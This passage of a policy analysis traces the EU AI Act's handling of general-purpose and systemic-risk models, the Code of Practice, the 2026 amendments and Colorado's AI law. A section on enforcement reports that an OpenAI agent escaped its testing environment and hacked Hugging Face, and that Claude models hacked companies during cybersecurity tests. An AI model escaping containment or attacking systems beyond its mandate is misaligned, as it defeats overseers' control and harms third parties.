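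In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which scientists and people from industry asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to develop shared safety protocols that, as *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recounts, would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In April a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied to the letter. They promised rules for very powerful AI and called for a world summit, but did not take up the proposed pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

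| Text | What it would do about general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No specific rules |
| Council position, December 2022 | Extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, once the Commission had adapted them |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Make developers of "foundation models" reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law |
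| Joint paper by France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Leave the models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation duties for all general-purpose models, and further duties for those with systemic risk |

Parliament's version reads like an extension of its work on rights. The idea of a separate, stricter tier for the most capable models gained support in the negotiations that followed, and in November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models of any kind. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. This was the competitiveness framing, and it was tied to particular companies. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young firms that their governments hoped would catch up with the Americans. *Comparative Global AI Regulation*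 (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes President Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. The three governments lost on the principle, because the duties for models are binding, but they did better on the details. Codes remained as a way for companies to show that they comply, and developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models carry systemic risk. The winning side kept its policy core and gave ground on secondary matters, roughly as Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would predict.

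### The split in Brussels civil society

Advocates of stricter rules had different reasons for wanting them. Fenner compared the policy and campaign documents of civil society organisations that tried to influence the Act, and found two camps in Brussels. Traditional digital-rights groups treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue, while newer groups that work only on AI pressed for measures against existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival.

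The rights camp's 2023 campaign fits this finding. That July, four months after the call for a pause, 150 organisations wrote to the EU institutions about surveillance in public places, the right to claim asylum and software that is supposed to predict emotions. ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people's rights* (2023) summarises their demands as empowering affected people, limiting discriminatory surveillance and resisting lobbying by large technology companies.

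Fenner explains the split by the groups' institutional, organisational and financial circumstances. This is plausible. An organisation that has spent fifteen years on privacy has lawyers, allies and funders who expect it to continue, and it would treat the AI Act as the next law to work on. A group founded to prevent an AI disaster has no reason to spend its few staff on border surveillance. If Fenner is right, the two camps could read the same evidence about ChatGPT and still ask Parliament for different things, so more evidence wouldn't have brought them together.

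The camps were never fully separate, though. The Future of Life Institute signed the rights groups' statement in 2021, and two organisations known for their work on advanced AI joined a rights campaign in 2025. Fenner's method also measures what groups chose to emphasise, not what influenced legislators. The newer groups' influence remains disputed. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* presents effective altruism, a movement with close ties to several AI-safety groups, as competing with others to decide which risks regulators put first.

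### What happened to the language of risk

EU documents should show whether the catastrophic-risk framing took over the debate. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the spread of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act coincided with changes in how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk. The researchers used guided BERTopic, a topic model that groups passages by similarity of meaning, and supplied words to steer the grouping. They combined it with qualitative content analysis, in which people interpret the texts.

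The topic model identified themes of cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and the consequences of risks at scale. Extinction and loss of control were not among them. The theme of scale comes closest to the idea of systemic risk, but it suits a rights advocate as well as a catastrophe researcher, since a biased model used by thousands of companies is also a risk at scale. A topic model can't show who persuaded whom, and the words supplied to it influence its results. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of extinction spread widely in Brussels.

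Parliament's narratives seem to have changed even less. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who found that the narratives in parliamentary documents stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024, despite the release of ChatGPT. These narratives combined a belief that politicians can govern AI effectively with calls for coordinated regulation. Loss of control fits poorly with them if it means that people might fail to govern AI at all. It fits much better if it is treated as one more risk that a regulator can manage.

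Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, sees a larger shift in the meaning of "safety". In the 2021 draft, the word mostly meant the safety of people and appeared alongside health and fundamental rights. In December 2023, a Parliament press release announced a deal to ensure that AI itself "is safe", which Deepak P takes as a sign that attention had moved away from hidden harms such as discrimination. One press release is weak evidence for such a shift, particularly since this one mentions fundamental rights in the same sentence.

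*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) found a different change across eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. The emphasis shifted from ethics to enforcement, documentation and risk assessment, and the environment and the future of work received less attention. Part of this shift reflects the difference between an ethics guideline and a statute, but it is also consistent with Lake's idea that drafting favours arguments that somebody can turn into a task.

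### What the Act means by systemic risk

The definition, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, contains three conditions:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
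3. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on it and their customers.

Suppose a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, which no earlier model could do. Few would dispute that this risk meets all three conditions. Suppose the same model also writes slightly worse summaries of women's CVs, and 5,000 employers use it through hiring products. The bias harms a fundamental right and spreads at scale, but it is much less clear whether the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, because an older, weaker model could have the same bias. The later dispute over the Code of Practice was largely about this condition.

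Regulators also need to know which models to look at. Under the Commission's text of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations on numbers). A common rule of thumb for estimating this total is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed it.

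Chun and colleagues report that negotiators settled on 10^25 as the middle ground between 10^24 and 10^26, which opposing sides in Parliament and the Commission had put forward. Nothing special happens to a model between those two figures. A compute threshold is appealing because a company can calculate how much compute a model will use before training ends, whereas it has to test the model to find dangerous capabilities.

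The Act allows exceptions to the threshold in both directions. A company whose model is above it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission can consider how many people use the model and what tools the model can access, according to its questions and answers on the subject. It can also change the threshold without a new law.

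Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties on documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds four more for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing the model. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

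The incident reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission is the sole supervisor of general-purpose model developers, whereas dozens of national authorities supervise companies that sell high-risk systems such as hiring software. It can demand information, get access to a model and order a recall, although *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the start of these powers to August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

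### Turning the duties into commitments

The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't specify how. For hiring software, harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details. No standard existed for systemic risk, so the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until there is one. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

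Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), around 1,000 stakeholders took part in working groups and workshops, and model providers also had separate workshops. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk. Its chairs were Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had signed the 2023 call for a pause.

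The chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, takes a provider through a cycle that it must complete at least once before putting a model on the market:

1. The provider adopts a Safety and Security Framework. This document defines tiers of risk, says which level of risk is acceptable and why, and outlines the precautions for each tier. It also estimates when the company expects its models to reach a higher tier than any has so far.
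2. It identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model, and writes scenarios for each.
3. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, and modelling and estimating the harm.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and goes through the steps again.

The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of its confirmation. Once the model is on the market, the provider must review the Framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. The provider also runs lighter tests throughout development.

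This is product-safety law again, applied to the worst things a model might do. As with the hiring program, the company is the first to judge what is acceptable. Two differences matter for loss of control. The regulator receives the company's reasoning without having to ask for it. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle where science doesn't yet permit a complete assessment, and calls on companies to extrapolate from current trends. Without a provision like this, a provider could point out that loss of control has no accepted probability and end its assessment there.

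The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists four risks that providers must always treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To identify other systemic risks, providers start from a list of broad types. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives these as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Providers compile the risks of these types that could stem from the model, consider their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic.

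If a company considers bias in its model and concludes that it isn't a systemic risk, it doesn't have to analyze the bias further under the Code. For loss of control, the company has to write scenarios, run evaluations and produce an estimate, even if it thinks the danger is remote.

### Why the rights groups objected

The third draft, in March 2025, had protected fundamental rights less than the final text. It moved risks to those rights into an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". About sixteen organisations and individuals protested to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). They mainly objected that assessing these risks had become optional. Developers would choose which risks to rights to examine, outside assessors would check only those, and companies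 building on a model could not demand information about the rest. The signatories were equally worried about child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people.

The drafters had three reasons for the change, and the signatories answered each of them.

One argument was that many companies already had safety frameworks, so a Code that resembled them would be easy to follow. The signatories replied that nearly all of those frameworks ignored human rights, and a Code modelled on them would do the same. This seems right, and it helps explain why catastrophic risk did well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been writing policies on biological weapons and cyberattacks before the Code existed, so a duty to assess such risks extended work they were already doing.

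The drafters also argued that harm to rights depends on how a model is used. According to a summary by the Sydney law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the reasoning is that developers can't know every later use, so responsibility belongs with the companies that build the applications. This is partly right, since the developer of a general model doesn't know which employer will reject which applicant. But the signatories pointed out that pre-training and fine-tuning also create risks to rights. The drafters' argument would also exclude risks that the Code does cover, such as cyberattacks, which depend on their setting too. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on system safety engineering to argue that safety is never a property of a model alone, because it also depends on software, operators and organisations. The Code applies this principle to the risks it covers, and expects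 providers to take foreseeable software and system design into account.

The last argument was a legal one about the word "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The drafters read the definition as covering only risks that high-impact capabilities cause. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this too narrow and cited Recital 110 of the Act, an explanatory passage that gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. The Act's negotiators took the same side in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), complaining that the Code confused the test for identifying powerful models with the list of dangers those models present. In their view, once a model is in the category, its provider must address every large-scale risk it poses, including those that come from its having millions of users.

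The negotiators knew what they had meant, but the text they passed is unclear. Condition 1 supports the drafters' reading. The mention of fundamental rights in condition 2, the examples in the recital, and the Commission's power to designate a model for its impact all support the rights groups' reading. A court could plausibly adopt either reading.

The final Code brought rights back into the list that every provider must work through, but kept them out of the four risks it always treats as systemic. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights, but he also thought that model providers had won important concessions. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with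 video, welcomed the final text as a significant step but objected to closed-door talks with industry during the drafting.

### Who signed

Signing is voluntary, but *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. It also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) later listed 21 for the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others are small firms with no model near the threshold, so the safety chapter does not apply to their current models.

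Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies were on the first list of signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the other two as overreach. So one frontier developer found it easier to promise an assessment of loss of control than to accept the Code's terms on copyright.

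### A victory or a vague term?

On one reading, the catastrophic-risk coalition won. In early 2021 the bill did not cover its concerns. By the summer of 2025 the leading Western developers, apart from Meta, had agreed to assess loss of control and weapons risks before every major release, under a chapter that one of the cause's best-known advocates had helped to write. Rights groups were far more numerous and had a longer history in Brussels, but they could not get discrimination onto the same short list of risks.

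The coalition's victory looks smaller when compared with what it asked for. Its most famous demand was to stop training, but the Act does not stop anyone from training a model, and the Code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. IAPP reported that safety advocates joined the rights groups in complaining that the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. The studies of EU language offer little evidence that legislators had come to share the coalition's beliefs.

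The other reading is that "systemic risk" passed because it was vague. Legislators worried about bioweapons could point to public security in the definition, those worried about discrimination could point to fundamental rights, and those worried about Mistral could note that few models would qualify. If so, the disagreement should have returned as soon as somebody had to list the risks. It did in March 2025, when the people who had negotiated the definition accused those applying it of misreading it.

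The vagueness of "systemic risk" therefore explains the vote on the Act better than a victory for the coalition does. It doesn't explain the Code, because the same broad wording could have produced a list headed by discrimination. By then the decision had moved from elected politicians to appointed experts working to a deadline, who needed risks that developers could test for in a model and that companies would agree to test for. The coalition was better prepared than its rivals to meet that need, because catastrophic risk already had tests, company policies and representation in the drafting.

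The catastrophic-risk framing's gains in the code of practice are less secure than the Act itself. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risk, but the rule that loss of control always counts as a systemic risk is in a voluntary code, which experts can revise and a harmonised standard may replace. A company that stays outside the code, as Meta has, must still satisfy the Commission that it assesses systemic risks adequately. If it left out loss of control, the Commission would have to argue from the Act's definition of systemic risk and a recital that the assessment should include it, much as the rights groups had to argue for including discrimination.

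## The EU's 2026 amendments: what was postponed and what was kept

In November 2025, fifteen months after the AI Act entered into force, the European Commission proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider effort to cut paperwork for European companies. The high-risk duties had not yet started to apply, so companies that disliked them had a chance to get them removed before having to comply. Opponents of the rules for general-purpose models also had a chance to change those rules, because Parliament and the Council can change other parts of an act while amending it.

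### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* warned that the duties would start on that date unless the amendments became law first. Parliament adopted its own amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they missed that date because they disagreed about Annex I, the Act's list of product-safety laws, which helps determine when AI inside a product counts as high-risk.

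Parliament and the Council had a deal by 13 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June with 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved it on 29 June. The amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the 2 August deadline.

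| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's first eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to investigate and fine the developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
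| Ban on "nudifier" apps and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments changed some rules as well as dates. They removed machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.

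Other amendments both help and hinder the protection of rights. Checking whether software treats ethnic groups differently may require data on ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, and the amendments extend that permission to deployers and to other AI systems, under strict conditions. Equality bodies and similar authorities can still obtain companies' documentation, but must now request it through the market surveillance authority.

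### Was the change cosmetic?

In the preamble to the amendments, lawmakers justify the delay on practical grounds. They say that standards were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and compliance was therefore costing more than they had expected. They also promise that protection of health, safety and rights will not fall. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, supports the claim that standards were late. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

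The lack of standards was also industry's best argument. A maker of hiring software would have had to decide by August 2026 whether its data was "sufficiently representative", with no standard setting out what regulators would accept, and might have had to redo the work once a standard appeared. Machinery makers were concerned about having to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same product.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and so wanted deeper cuts. This criticism is largely right about stand-alone systems, since a provider of hiring software will face nearly the same duties in December 2027 that it would have faced in August 2026. It is less convincing about machinery, where lawmakers replaced the regime,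 and about the staff-training duty, which they left with little content.

Rights advocates see the delay itself as harmful. Until December 2027, the Act will not require providers to test a hiring program for bias, employers to tell applicants about the program, or public bodies to assess its effect on applicants' rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

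### Why postponement is not repeal

The Act's supporters lost a secondary point, the date, but kept their policy core. The duties are still in the Act, with fixed dates, and will start to apply unless Parliament and the Council pass another law to stop them. Opponents therefore have to find a majority, whereas after a repeal supporters would have had to find one for new rules. Providers also have a reason to keep preparing, and standards committees have a reason to keep working.

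But the delay will have some permanent effects. The Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027, for example, can keep selling the same version to private employers from 2028 on without meeting the high-risk duties. The amendments clarify that selling a single unit before the start date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Without the omnibus, the cutoff would have been August 2026. The exemption is less useful for software that developers rewrite every few months than for a stable product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

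A second delay is also possible. If most standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, companies could repeat the argument that worked in 2026. The preamble tells the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays", but sets no penalty for failure.

### What stayed, and who enforces it

Parliament and the Council kept the core rules for general-purpose models unchanged, including the definition of systemic risk, the compute threshold, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the fines. This is weak evidence that the rules are durable, because the omnibus was mainly about the high-risk rules and these provisions faced no strong challenge.

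One small amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The Code's rule that loss of control always counts as a systemic risk therefore lost one route to firmer legal status. A harmonised standard could still provide that status, but the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

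The AI Office, by contrast, gained powers. It now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as the model itself. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on one of its models, it would generally answer to the AI Office for both the tool and the model. When supervising these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties until a company complies.

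The AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. They include fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office has few people to enforce the rules. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the Office's evaluation unit.

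In July an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, had complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

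The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, saw the requests as the end of a very cooperative period. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

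In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), adds that the Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and asked them for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

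Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that come from development as well as from use. If the exemption applies, the Act will be weakest at the stage when a developer may first discover that it can't contain a model.

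### Why the result was uneven

Late standards, the official explanation, clearly account for some of the pattern but not all of it. General-purpose models had no harmonised standards either, yet their rules went ahead with the Code of Practice as a substitute. For high-risk systems, the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications where standards are missing. These were late too, so part of the delay reflects the Commission's own choices about what to work on. Missing standards also cannot explain why machinery left the main regime while lifts, toys and medical devices stayed in it.

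The readiness of the regulators fits better. High-risk rules depend mostly on national authorities, and Yicai reported that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The rules for models depend on one regulator, the AI Office, which already existed and had a case in which it might use its powers. In the months before August, Anthropic declined a meeting with Members of the European Parliament who wanted to discuss the cyber risks of its Mythos model, saying the invitation had come at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the Office would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once its powers began. The July hacks can't explain why the rules survived, because both final votes took place in June.

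The number of firms affected supports the same explanation. High-risk duties reach software companies, manufacturers, banks, employers and public bodies in every member state, so nearly every minister hears from someone who must pay for them. Only a few companies train models with systemic risk. The rules for models were not weakened, even though a small group of rich companies can organise more easily than thousands of small ones. The likely reason is that most of these companies are American, while many of the firms that benefit from the delay are European. A legislator worried about Europe's competitiveness gains little by relieving OpenAI of a duty to assess its models. The rest of the package fits this account, since lawmakers extended several concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones but shortened the extra time the Commission had proposed for companies to mark AI-generated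 content.

The strength of each coalition is harder to judge. Rights groups couldn't prevent the delay, while the AI-safety groups' main gains survived. But the rules for models had applied for almost a year, and most of the relevant companies had signed the Code. Suspending duties that companies already carry out is harder to defend than postponing duties that nobody has begun. Timing, regulators and the distribution of costs can explain most of the result, even if the coalition concerned with catastrophic risk wasn't the stronger one.

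### The nudifier ban

The law that postponed protection against biased hiring software also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP and one of Parliament's lead negotiators, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

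The ban covers some general image generators as well as apps that advertise the service. A company may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The company must also correct misuse that people report. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The preamble describes the harm in terms of violence against women and rights such as dignity and privacy, but the test for general image generators takes its criteria of foreseeable misuse, adequate precautions and correction after sale from product safety.

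This time, lawmakers let the ban take effect before the guidance was complete. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission's consultation on draft guidelines will run until 8 January 2027. The comparison with hiring software isn't exact, because a ban needs less technical detail than a risk management system. Still, companies have to judge what counts as a "reasonable and adequate" safeguard, a standard no more precise than "sufficiently representative" data.

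The main difference is probably how easily people can see the harm. A fake nude image has an identifiable victim, an obvious wrong and an obvious remedy, so it supplies all of Entman's elements of a frame. People can recognise the harm without statistics, whereas a rejected job applicant has no picture to show a legislator. Kaminski and Selbst noticed that the Act's original bans followed well-known news stories, and the new ban continues that pattern.

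The ban on nudifier apps had advantages besides vividness. Few respectable companies would defend these apps in public, and the ban threatens far fewer business models than the high-risk rules do. Because the ban and the delay were in the same package, MEPs could not vote against the delay without also voting against the ban. That may help explain why 174 members abstained and only 57 voted no.

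## Colorado and the Council of Europe: rights without product-safety law

In the EU, product-safety law supplied the procedures and regulators that turned rights into duties for companies. Colorado and the Council of Europe adopted the fundamental-rights framing in 2024 without most of those procedures and regulators. In May, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, but the legislature voted to replace the law two years later, before anyone had enforced it. In September, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature. The treaty lets each country choose how to deal with private companies.

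### The duty of care in Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado AI Act, or Senate Bill 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined such discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a program that put women at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

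Reasonable care is the standard American courts use in negligence cases. If the hiring program shortlists 30 percent of qualified men and 20 percent of equally qualified women, that gap alone would not have breached the duty. The attorney general would have had to show that a careful company would have found the gap and done more about it. Like the EU's rule on acceptable risk, the standard sets no numerical limit, and Colorado left judges to decide how large a gap is permissible.

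The law also listed concrete steps. If a company took them, courts would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes many of these steps. Developers had to document their systems' uses, training data and limitations, publish an inventory of use cases, and report known discrimination risks to the attorney general and to deployers within 90 days of discovering them. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and carry out an impact assessment when they first used a system and every year after.

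Some of this resembles product-safety law. But Colorado required no conformity check before sale, and it had no standards organisations or market surveillance authorities to rely on. The law gave individuals no new right to sue, and only the attorney general could enforce it.

### From reservations to repeal

Consumer and digital-rights groups supported the law, while technology companies and business associations opposed it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. In a letter to legislators, he objected that discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent. American employment law has covered some unintended effects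 since the 1970s, so the law departed less from existing practice than his letter suggested. Polis also made the competitiveness argument, warning that different rules in every state would hold back innovation.

Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular session in 2025, and Polis called a special session in August. By then the act's cost to the state had become an issue. According to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, the state's budget director estimated it at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis at up to $6 million. The special session produced only a delay, which Polis signed on 28 August. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that the start moved from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

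On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, arguing that the law was unconstitutional. The federal government joined the case on 24 April, as part of a wider effort to displace state AI laws. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argued that the law forced developers themselves to discriminate by race and sex.

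Weiser agreed not to enforce the law until the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that the agreement also covers any law that replaces it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and that Polis signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes him calling the earlier law "pretty aggressive". The lawsuit probably hurried the legislature, but officials had already been trying to rewrite the law since 2024.

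| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Developers | Document the system, publish an inventory of uses, report known discrimination risks | Document the system's uses, training data and known limitations; report significant updates |
| Deployers | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessments | Records for three years |
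| People affected | Notice, correction of data and an appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, correction of data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, who must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation if the case arises before 2030 |

Under the 2026 law, the retail chain has to post a notice that it uses the hiring program, tell rejected applicants what part the program played, and offer many of them a review by a trained person. But neither the chain nor the software company has to find out whether the program shortlists fewer women. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, adds in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of such systems are exempt. Most health-care providers, for example, have few duties except when they make employment decisions.

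### Where the law stands now

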